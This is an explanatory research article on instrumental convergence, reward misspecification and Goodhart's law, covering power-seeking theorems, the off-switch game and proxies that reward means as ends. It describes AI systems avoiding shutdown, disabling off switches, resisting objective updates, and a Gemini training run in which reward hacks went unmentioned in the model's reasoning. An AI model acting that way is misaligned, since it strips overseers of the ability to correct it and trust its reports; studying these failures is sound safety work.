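# Proxy objectives and instrumental goals: how much of a reward function must be specified

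## Rewards, instrumental goals and three ways a reward can be left unspecified

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will find many of the same means useful. For example, a machine that makes paperclips and a machine that proves theorems would both achieve less if shut down, so both have a reason to avoid it. AI safety researchers use this idea to predict how capable systems might behave without knowing exactly what goals those systems will have. Most of the formal work borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives numerical scores, and learns to maximize their total.

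### A robot in a four-state house

A simple example is a cleaning robot that is always in one of four *states*: in the hall, cleaning the kitchen, cleaning the study, or off. An *action* is a choice open to the robot in a state. From the hall, it can go to the kitchen, where crumbs keep falling and it can clean for ever, or to the study, where the dust is thick but a loose cable permanently shuts it off after one step. The states, the actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next (here always 0 or 1) describe the environment. Adding a *reward function*, which gives a number to each state, makes this a Markov decision process (MDP). In this example, the reward per step is 1 in the kitchen, 3 in the study, and 0 in the hall or when the robot is off.

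A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Comparing two policies means adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The *discount rate*, a number γ between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, and a reward two steps away by γ². The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from there on. From the hall, going to the study has a value of 3γ, and going to the kitchen has a value of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which adds up to γ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, the kitchen's value is 9 and the study's is 2.7. With γ = 0.5, the kitchen's value is 1 and the study's is 1.5. The two are equal at γ = 2/3. An *optimal policy* obtains the highest possible expected discounted reward, so the optimal robot cleans the kitchen if γ is above 2/3. If γ is lower, it goes to the study, where it wrecks itself to collect a large amount of dust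 once.

The reward function has no entry for staying in working order. Being off scores zero, the same as standing in the hall, and the far-sighted robot avoids the cable only because a robot that is off collects no crumbs. This depends on the rewards chosen. If the off state gave a reward of 2 per step and the other rewards stayed the same, then at γ = 0.9 the study would be worth 18.9 and the kitchen 9, so the optimal robot would go straight to the cable.

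It therefore helps to consider the environment separately from the rewards. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) start with a "rewardless MDP", an environment with no reward function specified, and then study what optimal policies do under different reward functions.

All this assumes that a stream of numbers can express a goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that it can express everything people mean by goals and purposes, a claim known as the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out which requirements a set of goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it outright. Results about MDPs depend on those requirements being met.

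### The instrumental convergence thesis

A *terminal goal* (many philosophers write "final goal") is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps achieve another goal. For the far-sighted robot, collecting dust and crumbs is a terminal goal and avoiding the cable is an instrumental one.

The claim that some instrumental goals are nearly universal goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Omohundro's example, in the transcript of *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess-playing robot. If someone turns the robot off, it can't play any more chess, so shutdown is about the worst outcome by its own measure. It has a reason to improve itself, because a better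 algorithm would improve all its future games. Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess. An agent that loves books also has a reason to protect that goal, because if someone altered it to burn books, it would work against everything it now pursues.

The argument needs a premise about how such agents decide. Omohundro supposes that they come to act as if they maximised expected utility, and he defends this with an example of circular preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep travelling between the three, spending time and energy without ending up better off by their own standards. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has an incentive to remove such flaws, though the strength of that incentive is open to doubt. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, points out that an agent loses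 little by staying somewhat incoherent if there is no clever bookmaker to exploit it, and may save effort.

Bostrom, a philosopher, also gave the thesis the wording that most later authors quote. Certain instrumental values, he wrote, raise the chance that an agent achieves its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses five:

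- self-preservation
- keeping one's terminal goals intact
- cognitive enhancement
- better technology
- resource acquisition

Fourie (2025) surveys the literature in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* and still finds much the same list, with "power-seeking" now a broad term that includes keeping options open. He also says that the empirical evidence is limited.

Bostrom qualified the thesis more than popular versions do. Self-preservation follows only for goals that extend some way into the future, and a program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need to become more intelligent. An agent may even have reason to change its own terminal goals, for instance so that others can trust it to keep an agreement. Accumulating resources is useful when they are easy to acquire, but may not be for an agent that lacks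 the technology or has equally strong rivals. A modest goal does not prevent an agent from accumulating resources when doing so requires no sacrifice. For example, an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to recheck that it had made 32.

Bostrom also disliked the word "drive". Most adults fill out a tax return, which serves many of their other goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The thesis is about reasons an agent can work out, so it applies better to agents that are more capable of working them out.

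Bostrom's sentence combines two claims, which Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. *Goal Realization* is the claim that some things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those things. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. This difficulty doesn't arise in the four-state house, because a single number already combines all of the robot's goals. An agent with several goals has to trade them off against one another, and the result depends on what the goals are.

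The thesis matters for prediction because it seems to need so little information. Bostrom presents it as a way to anticipate an agent's behaviour "even if we know virtually nothing" about its terminal goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines a goal as convergent if an instrumentally rational agent with randomly generated terminal goals would more likely than not pursue it. The terminal goals are random to represent the position of an observer who knows nothing about them.

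### Who does not know the reward?

People who worry about AI systems often say that nobody can fully specify a system's reward. This phrase conflates three questions, one about the designer, one about whoever is predicting the agent, and one about the agent itself. The example of a household robot is enough to distinguish them.

Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)* recounts a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a domestic robot looking after hungry children. The fridge is empty, and the robot's cameras detect the family cat. The robot cannot weigh the cat's nutritional value against its sentimental value.

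Suppose the manufacturer rewarded this robot for the nutritional value of the dinners it serves and forgot about pets. Suppose also that the manual prints the whole reward function and the robot calculates with exactly those numbers. Then only the designer has left something out, which is called **designer's ignorance**. What the family wants is the *true objective*, and nutritional value is the *proxy objective* that stands in for it. Anyone who has read the manual can foresee the problem.

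*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) models this situation with a true reward r\* and a proxy r̂. The agent has learned a great deal about its environment and picks the policy that scores highest on r̂. It does not know r\*, but it is not uncertain about its own reward, because r\* plays no part in its choice. Training today's large models involves the same gap between proxy and true objective. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers build the proxy from human annotations, labels produced by other AI systems, or automatic checkers, and the reward is misspecified whenever the proxy fails to preserve the true objective's ranking of outputs. By that definition, a proxy that gives every output the wrong score is not misspecified if it still ranks the outputs correctly.

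Goodhart's law, as repeated in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The resulting damage varies greatly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes between cases where the true objective falls to its minimum as an agent increases the proxy and cases where both rise together.

An incomplete instruction differs from an incomplete reward. Thorstad told OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, a scenario from Russell. The model refused and gave moral reasons. Its training had evidently supplied much that the instruction left out. One chat answer is weak evidence of what a system would do under heavy optimisation, but it shows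 that a model can be guided by more than the text a user types.

Suppose the manufacturer fixes the robot by writing a reward function that covers the cat, the children's allergies and everything else the family cares about, and installs it correctly. A neighbour who watches the robot through the window but has never seen the manual cannot tell whether its job is to cook, guard the house or teach the piano. This is **predictor's ignorance**, because the reward function is fully specified and only the neighbour doesn't know what it is. The neighbour can still guess that the robot will recharge its battery, since it needs power for any of these jobs.

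The guess that the robot will recharge is as good for the repaired robot as for the one that cooked the cat, because a robot with a flawless reward still has a reason to recharge. Instrumental goals are therefore not, by themselves, evidence that the designer made a mistake. A mistake can, however, change whether people object to the results.

In the last version, the family has again written down everything that matters and the neighbour has read the list, but it is locked in a drawer where the robot can't read it. In this case, called **agent's ignorance**, the robot's reward depends on how well its conduct fits the list, and the robot can only estimate the list's contents by watching the family or asking them. An ordinary reinforcement learner also starts out without knowing which states are rewarded, but it receives rewards as it acts, whereas this robot never does. If the robot assigns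 even a modest probability to the cat being precious, asking first is worth a late dinner. The neighbour, who knows the list, can predict both that the robot will ask and what the family will answer.

Uncertainty of this kind can weaken a standard instrumental goal, avoiding shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) models a robot that can act at once and bypass its human overseer, shut itself down, or leave the human free to switch it off. If the human is somewhat rational and the robot is unsure what the human wants, the robot has an incentive to leave the switch alone.

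In practice the different kinds of ignorance often occur together, and an engineer can sometimes trade one for another. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a designer who had only certain training scenarios in mind. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about the true objective, interpreted in light of those scenarios, and plans cautiously when it meets something new. If its makers had tested such a robot only in homes with full fridges and no pets, it would take a reward function that never mentions cats as a sign that nobody had thought about them, and it would be unsure how much they matter.

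Turner and colleagues' theorems on power-seeking are about optimal policies. A policy can be optimal only relative to a definite reward, so the agent acts as if it knew its reward perfectly. The observer is uncertain about the reward, and Turner and colleagues represent the observer's beliefs as a probability distribution over reward functions. They note that an engineer might know the environment a system will enter without knowing the exact form of the extra rewards that shape its training, and someone thinking about future agents knows even less. The theorems don't depend on whether the reward matches what any designer wanted.

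Turner and colleagues state that their results also apply when everyone knows which reward the agent will optimise. But an observer who knows both the reward and the environment could in principle work out the optimal policy directly, without asking what most other reward functions favour. The theorems are therefore useful for prediction when the observer does not know the reward.

How much of a reward function must a designer write down, an observer know, or an agent be sure of before anyone can predict which instrumental goals the agent will pursue?

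## What happens when a proxy leaves something out

The robot that cooked the cat followed a reward function with an omission. Most accounts of how much harm one omission can do, and whether harder optimisation makes things better or worse, start from Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The better-known wording about measures and targets comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) point out in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.

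### Four mechanisms

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms by which a proxy can diverge from a goal. One of these, *regressional* Goodhart, requires only an imperfect correlation between the two. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. The tallest candidate probably isn't the best one, because selecting the highest score also selects for errors in the score. This mechanism is the easiest to deal with, because a team that knows how weakly height correlates with skill can discount the score accordingly.

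In *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated over an ordinary range but not outside it. Among ordinary dinners, the family may well prefer the more nutritious ones. But if a robot searches over everything edible in the house, its options include the cat, which is nutritious but not something the family wants to eat. Records of past dinners would not show this problem because they cover only the ordinary range.

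*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a third factor causes both the proxy and the goal, so raising the proxy directly does not raise the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates this with a reward model, a program that developers train to score a language model's answers. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so the reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. A language model that optimises for its scores will then write longer answers that are no better.

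The last mechanism is *adversarial*. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines it as adversaries trying to game the chosen proxy. For example, a food supplier could print inflated nutrition labels for the robot to read. The trained system can also be the adversary. The models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* were too weak to act as adversaries, and the paper warns that its findings may not hold for models that can.

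### Omitted attributes that share a resource

These mechanisms explain why a proxy fails, but not how much people lose when it does. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked this out for one kind of proxy, which increases with some of the things people care about and omits the rest.

Suppose a town has 10 units of water a day and cares about its crops, which get a units, and its river, which gets b. Its true utility is ln a + ln b, so each further unit adds less. At the start, the crops and the river get 2 units each, 6 units are unused, and utility is 1.39. The town then puts a robot in control of the pumps, with a reward that counts only a.

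The robot first sends the spare water to the crops, which doubles utility to 2.77 at (8, 2). The whole supply is now in use, so any more water for the crops has to come from the river. Utility then falls to 2.20 at (9, 1) and to about 0 at (9.9, 0.1), well below where it started. The robot's own score rises throughout. The robot never passes through the best possible split, (5, 5), which gives a utility of 3.22.

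The general model has L attributes. True utility increases with each one, but a shared constraint limits how much the world can contain at once, so increasing any attribute leaves less room for the others. The proxy also increases with each attribute it counts, but it counts fewer than L. The robot moves step by step through feasible states and eventually maximizes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot works, so their result doesn't depend on a particular algorithm.

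They first prove that if the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If the river still had water, the robot could give a little more to the crops and score higher. The lowest possible level might be tolerable, though. If a law of nature kept at least 0.42 units in the river, the town would never end up worse off than it began, because 0.42 × 9.58 is about 4, the same as the 2 × 2 it started with.

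Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. It concerns the set of feasible states whose utility is at least some level u. If this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u, however low, then optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually drive utility down to u or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is not compact for some u, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy. Loosely, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. The town's logarithmic utility satisfies the condition. A utility of a + b would not, because each unit the river lost would be replaced by an equally valuable unit of crops, and the total would stay at 10 however far the robot went.

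So the theorem applies only when, besides the omission, there are diminishing returns or something like them, the attributes compete for the same resource, the omitted attribute can fall a long way, and the robot never stops. The robot has no reason to touch an omitted attribute that competes with nothing, as the photographs on the family's wall do not compete with dinner. Competition is common, though. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. An even split of 5 each gives a total of 20. A proxy that counts only revenue and engagement does best with about 7.1 of each and none of the rest, for a total of about 14. In their simulation, utility rises at first and then falls below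 its starting level, and the same happens for every other pair of attributes the proxy might count.

One remedy they examine is to require the robot to keep every omitted attribute at its present level. Each gain on a suitable proxy is then a true gain, and the town's robot stops at (8, 2). But the designer would have to protect a large set of things without knowing what is in it.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals a human looks at the state of the world and gives the robot a new objective, keeps the old one or switches the robot off. This guarantees nothing if the robot might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the safest choice is then to switch it off at once. But if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the human to react, the human can reward whichever attribute matters most at the moment. At (8, 2) an extra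 unit for the river is worth about four times as much as one for the crops, so the town should start rewarding b. The robot will then move water back to the river. At (5, 5) the two are worth the same, and the town has to step in again before the robot goes further.

### When the error has heavy tails

The town's proxy leaves out the river completely. Many other proxies measure roughly the right thing, with some error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write this as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal, M is the measure and ξ is the discrepancy between them. For example, a university might want to hire good scientists (G) and rank applicants by their citations (M). If G and ξ are independent and ξ varies much less than G, then M and G correlate closely across all applicants. But the university hires only from the top of the list, so it needs the correlation to hold there too.

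The answer depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose half the applicants have a true merit of 1 and the other half 0. To score 11, a good applicant needs an error of 10 and a bad one needs an error of 11. The table shows how many times more likely a score is to belong to a good applicant than to a bad one under three distributions of error: a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an exponential distribution with a rate of 1.5, and a power law in which the density of errors falls with the fourth power of their size.

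| Distribution of the error | Score of 2 | Score of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.5 | about 36,000 |
| Exponential | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Power law | 16 | 1.5 |

If the errors are normal, a higher score is always better evidence of merit. If they are exponential, raising the bar from 2 to 11 makes no difference to the merit of the people hired. If they follow a power law, a score of 11 mostly indicates an enormous error, and bad applicants get those nearly as often as good ones, so the university would have hired better people by accepting lower scores.

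El-Mhamdi and Hoang call it *weak* Goodhart when the correlation between measure and goal falls to zero among the top scorers, so that further selection is useless, and *strong* Goodhart when it becomes negative, so that further selection does harm. They prove that normal errors produce only a very weak effect, and that power-law errors with a thicker tail than the goal produce the strong one. If a measure's overall correlation with the goal is 0.99 and its errors are normal, their approximation implies that a selector can pick roughly the best one in 50 billion before the correlation breaks down. With heavy-tailed errors, they advise against selecting more narrowly than the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

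Even the strong effect has a limit in this model. As long as the error is independent of the goal, a better applicant is at least as likely as a worse one to clear any given bar, so hiring from the top of the list never does worse on average than hiring at random. "Harmful" here means worse than stopping sooner. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that this guarantee no longer holds if the size of the errors depends on the goal. If the worst options also have the thickest tail of errors, as could happen if only bad scientists bought fake citations, then selecting harder favours those options, and the expected value of G can fall without limit. Independence is therefore a strong assumption, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* does not make it.

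Checking which case applies is often hard, because a system that changes its surroundings can create heavy tails that were absent from the data its designers tested it on. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose suggestions gradually change what its user likes, and the strong effect appears even in this very simple setting.

### Hitting the wall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain the rise and fall of true reward in Markov decision processes (MDPs). Neither of the earlier models is an MDP.

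A policy's *occupancy measure* lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits counting less. Multiplying each frequency by the reward for that action in that state and adding the results gives the policy's expected reward. The occupancy measure is a point in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair, and the points that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces. A reward function gives a direction in this space, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction within the solid. The angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction measures how good the proxy is. If the angle is zero, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

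The town's water gives a two-dimensional version of this picture. The feasible region is a triangle bounded by the line a + b = 10, and the proxy points along the a axis. This picture represents each reward as a fixed direction, so let the true utility now be a + 2b, which points about 63° away from the proxy. The robot starts at (2, 2), where true utility is 6, and increases a until it reaches the boundary at (8, 2), where true utility is 12. It can still increase a by moving along the boundary, but this lowers true utility, which falls to 10 at (10, 0).

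Karwowski and colleagues show that the same thing happens in MDPs. If the angle is less than 90° and training starts in the interior, training at first increases both rewards. The path changes direction each time it meets a new face, and the true reward may then start to fall. The proxy reward gained per unit of distance also shrinks as training continues, so later turns are more dangerous than early ones.

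This suggests a stopping rule for a designer who doesn't know the true reward but is confident that it lies within some angle θ of the proxy. Training should stop when the next step would gain less proxy reward per unit of distance than sin θ times the length of the proxy arrow. In the town, the robot gains 1 per unit in the open and about 0.71 along the wall. The sine of 63° is 0.89, so the robot stops at (8, 2), where true utility peaks. If the designer had been sure that the angle was under 45°, the rule would have let the robot continue along the wall, which wouldn't reduce any true reward within 45° of the proxy.

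The rule guards against the worst true reward within the angle, which is usually not the actual one. If the town's true utility had been a + b/2, stopping would have kept the robot from raising it from 9 to 10. This loss was large in the experiments. Karwowski and colleagues trained agents on grid worlds, randomly generated MDPs and branching trees, with randomly drawn pairs of true and proxy rewards, producing 30,400 data points. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. Early stopping prevented the fall every time, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. If the true reward lies outside the angle the designer assumed, the guarantee no longer holds.

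The 19.3% figure comes from random rewards in small environments, so it should not be read as the failure rate of deployed systems. It does show that a misspecified proxy often does no harm of this kind. Karwowski and colleagues also summarise a more pessimistic result by Joar Skalse and others, that in any environment, and for any true reward, no non-trivial proxy is guaranteed to be unhackable. The two results are compatible because a proxy without that guarantee may still work most of the time.

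### A penalty on mentioning shortcuts

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which presents Google's safety work on its latest model, looks back at a small Gemini training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The designers wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but training partly rewarded it for not writing about them.

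Terms related to such hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, but the hacking itself did not decline. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks that the model mentioned fell by only about a tenth.

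This looks like causal Goodhart. Taking a shortcut made the model likely to write about it, so the writing was a useful sign of shortcuts. Training then suppressed the writing without suppressing the shortcuts. In a similar run in which the penalty no longer covered the model's reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports this reading. The figures can be explained without assuming that the model wanted to hide what it was doing, since training that favours silence will produce it whether or not the model has any goal that silence serves.

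### Whether the loss depends on instrumental goals

Goodhart's law in general doesn't require anything that seeks power or avoids shutdown either. A university that hires by citations loses out, though its list of applicants has no plans. A proxy can even do harm by making an agent *less* inclined to preserve itself. With γ = 0.5, the short-sighted robot in the four-state house goes to the dusty study and wrecks itself on the loose cable. If its owners also wanted a working robot, their reward function left that out, and they lose the robot because it doesn't try to preserve itself.

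Yet many people who worry about Goodhart's law in AI have something worse in mind than a poor hire. Alex Turner, the lead author of the theorems on power-seeking, discussed this with a reader in 2019, and the exchange brought out three claims of different strength. Let X be the proxy that an agent optimises and Y the true objective:

- The correlation between X and Y breaks.
- Y becomes harder for people to pursue.
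- Y falls, compared with a world in which nobody optimises X or Y.

The reader doubted that optimising X always lowers Y, and gave a symmetry argument. Let X be the number of paperclips and Y some arbitrary quantity that nobody is trying to influence, such as the ratio of bicycles on the moon to flying horses. If optimising X lowered every such quantity, it would lower both Y and 1 − Y, which is impossible because 1 − Y rises whenever Y falls. So optimising X should be as likely to raise an arbitrarily chosen quantity as to lower it.

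Human welfare is different because people have spent a long time arranging the world to keep it high, so most large disturbances will lower it. In the town, utility rose at first only because 6 units of water were unused. If people had already divided the water evenly before the robot arrived, utility (with the original logarithms) would have started at its maximum of 3.22, and the robot's first step would have lowered it.

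Turner accepted that Y need not fall, and claimed instead that Y generally becomes harder for people to optimise. This claim is about the utility people could attain if they tried, not the utility they have. In the town, utility is 1.39 before the robot arrives, but the townspeople could raise it to 3.22 by sharing out the spare water themselves. When the robot reaches (8, 2), utility is 2.77. If the robot won't give up its 8 units, 2.77 is also the most the townspeople can now get, so they are better off than before but can no longer reach 3.22.

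Turner attributed both the loss of prospects and the fall in Y to the agent's instrumental tendency to take power and resources from people. Without this tendency, Turner argued, one would expect only "evil" objectives, those that directly oppose human welfare, to have catastrophic results. A paperclip maximiser's objective does not directly oppose human welfare, but the maximiser can use the same land and energy that people use. Turner turned this into the *catastrophic convergence conjecture*, which holds that goals not aligned with human values tend to have optimal policies that lead to catastrophe because those policies seek power.

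The conjecture makes two independent claims, one about how often catastrophes result and one about their cause. The theorem about omitted attributes gives some support to both if "power" includes ordinary resources, because the town's robot ruins the river only to get its water. But unlimited harm doesn't *require* power-seeking. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, a selector that only picks the highest scores can make things arbitrarily bad, as long as the worst options have the largest errors. The word "tend" in the conjecture also has no definite meaning without a way of counting goals, which is a problem for the formal theorems on power-seeking too.

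Instrumental goals can also make an ordinary Goodhart loss harder to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that updating the proxy works only if the robot doesn't hinder the human's ability to update it. Their model assumes it won't, but a planning agent might. At (8, 2), a robot that cares only about crops has a reason to prevent the update, because it can expect nearly 10 units if the town leaves it alone and only 5 if the town starts rewarding the river.

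### Correct rewards and the same incentives

A correct reward function would not necessarily remove that reason. The repaired household robot still had a reason to recharge, although its reward function was flawless. A reward function that counts only nutritious dinners is correct for a family that cares about nothing else, but faulty for the family with the cat. If the two kitchens offer the same options, the robot will behave the same way in both.

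A correct reward function can change whether a robot acts on such a reason. Consider the far-sighted robot from the four-state house, for which years of cleaning the kitchen are worth 9. There is an even chance that its owner will switch it off before it starts, so disabling the switch would gain it 4.5 in expected reward. If the owner cares about having a working switch, a correct reward function might subtract 12 for disabling it, and the robot would leave it alone. If the designer forgot about the switch, the robot would disable it. The gain of 4.5 comes from the fact that a robot that is off cannot clean, so it is the same under both reward functions. The omission only removes the penalty that would have outweighed it.

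Better specification can therefore prevent many of the harms that follow from instrumental goals, but it won't reliably remove the goals themselves, because the designer's mistake didn't create them. The exception is a proxy that directly rewards a means, such as staying switched on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies this kind of mistake, in which the agent comes to pursue an instrumental goal for its own sake.

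## What happens when a proxy rewards means as well as ends

Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot notices that it works best with a full battery and adds a small reward for every minute it spends on its charger. The robot may then sit on the charger all day. Unlike the town's reward function in the water example, which omitted the river, this one has an extra entry for charging, which the owner wants only because it leads to clean floors.

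In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy show that a small reward for a means can produce the worst possible behaviour.

### A three-state example

Their agent starts in a *common state*, where the reward is 0. At each step that it tries to leave, it succeeds with probability ε and reaches an *instrumental state*, where the reward is −1 and it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to a *terminal state* with a large reward, M. Despite the name, the process doesn't end there, and the agent returns to the common state. The paper ranks policies by their average reward per step over the long run, so the agent is as far-sighted as possible.

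Let M = 100 and ε = 1/50. An agent that always moves on spends an average of 50 steps in the common state, one in the instrumental state and one in the terminal state. Each round takes 52 steps and earns 99, or about 1.90 per step. This is the intended policy and no other does better. The worst policy goes to the instrumental state and stays there, earning −1 per step.

Suppose the agent now optimises a proxy that is correct except at the instrumental state, where it gives a reward of M/20 = 5. Under this proxy, a full round earns 105 in 52 steps, or about 2.02 per step, while staying at the instrumental state earns 5 per step. The optimal policy for the proxy is therefore to stay there, which earns a true reward of −1 per step.

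Whether this happens depends on how long the wait is. A round takes 1/ε + 2 steps on average and gives a proxy reward of M + M/20, which is 21 times the proxy reward for one step at the instrumental state. Staying there is therefore better by the proxy when a round takes more than 21 steps on average, or equivalently when ε is below 1/19. This threshold doesn't depend on M, because the proxy's error grows with M. If ε is slightly above 1/19, the agent does exactly what its designer wanted and gets a true reward of about 4.7 per step, compared with −1 if ε is slightly below.

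### Conflating reward with value

The instrumental state has a low reward but a high value, because the large reward is only one step away, so a designer might naturally give it that 5.

Without discounting, the sum of future rewards would be infinite, so the paper subtracts the best achievable average (here 1.90) from the reward at every step. Only differences in value between states matter, so the common state's value can be set to 0. An agent already in the instrumental state has skipped an average wait of 50 steps, each of which falls 1.90 short of the average reward, so that state's value is about 95.2. The terminal state's value is 100 − 1.90, or about 98.1.

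| Reward function | Common | Instrumental | Terminal | Average for full rounds | Average for staying at the instrumental state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 | 1.90 | −1 |
| Proxy paying M/20 | 0 | 5 | 100 | 2.02 | 5 |
| Value used as reward | 0 | 95.2 | 98.1 | 3.72 | 95.2 |

Write V\* for this value when the agent acts optimally. A proxy r̂ *conflates* the true reward r with V\* if, apart from a change of scale and an added constant, it equals

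(1 − β)r + βV\*

for some β above 0 and up to 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. Positive rescaling and adding a constant don't matter because they leave the ranking of policies as it was. The proxy that pays M/20 has a β of about 0.06, so it is roughly 94% reward and 6% value. With M = 100 and ε = 1/50, the agent starts to prefer staying once β passes about 0.03.

The paper's main theorem is that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, the optimal policy for the proxy earns −1 under the true reward if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof in the extended version shows that ε below β/3 and M above 9/β² suffice. For 1% conflation, that means an average wait of more than 300 steps and a reward above 90,000. These bounds are looser than necessary, since the proxy already fails in the example with M = 100, well short of them.

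The theorem implies that any given degree of conflation, however slight, is disastrous in some environment, but not necessarily in every environment. In any one version of the three-state example, a small enough β does no harm. When M is very large, the limit on harmless β is roughly ε, so a designer must keep conflation lower when the wait for the real reward is longer.

### How preference learning produces conflation

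Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices instead of writing it by hand. A person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The standard method assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip and usually choose the clip with the higher total. It then looks for the reward function that best explains their choices.

People also care about what will happen after the clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of chess. Someone whose only goal is to win will often prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen, because that makes a win more likely. The paper models such a person as adding the rewards in the clip to the value of its final state.

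Suppose two clips start in the same state and last one step, one ending in state A and the other in B. Both have the same starting reward, so the person's choice depends on V\*(A) − V\*(B). The standard method treats that choice as evidence about r(A) − r(B). With unlimited comparisons of this kind that link all the states, the learned reward equals V\* plus a constant. The extended version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* proves this result, which is complete conflation (β = 1).

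In the three-state example, the agent then optimises the last row of the table and stays at the instrumental state. This happens for every ε between 0 and 1 if M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). At ε = 1/50, that threshold is about 1.02. The trip to the terminal state is worth making only if M is above 1, so almost any M that justifies the trip also causes the failure. This theorem covers only one-step comparisons. Longer clips should produce a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value, and the authors expect severe misalignment there too.

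A person's estimate of value also depends on beliefs, which may be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so thought the other corners were good places to be. A method that treats value as reward would make this false belief part of the robot's objective.

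Their remedy is to fit two functions to the choices, one for reward and one for value, and to give the agent only the reward. About 15,000 comparisons were enough to recover the shared goal from either person's choices, with an error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because the values then cancel out. But the simulated people followed the model of choice exactly, so the experiment doesn't show how well the remedy would work with real people.

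### Evidence from Atari games

Real annotators seem to reward progress. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games with reward models fitted to comparisons of clips under two seconds long. They told the annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the annotators still favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The resulting reward models had "reward pits" that trapped agents in repetitive, useless behaviour. In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, human labels did worse than simulated labels based on the game score. They did better in Beamrider, probably because rewarding progress helped the agent learn.

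*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* uses Montezuma's Revenge as its main illustration. The agent must climb a ladder to reach a key, but one trained agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high whenever the agent was on the ladder, so it could collect that reward indefinitely by staying.

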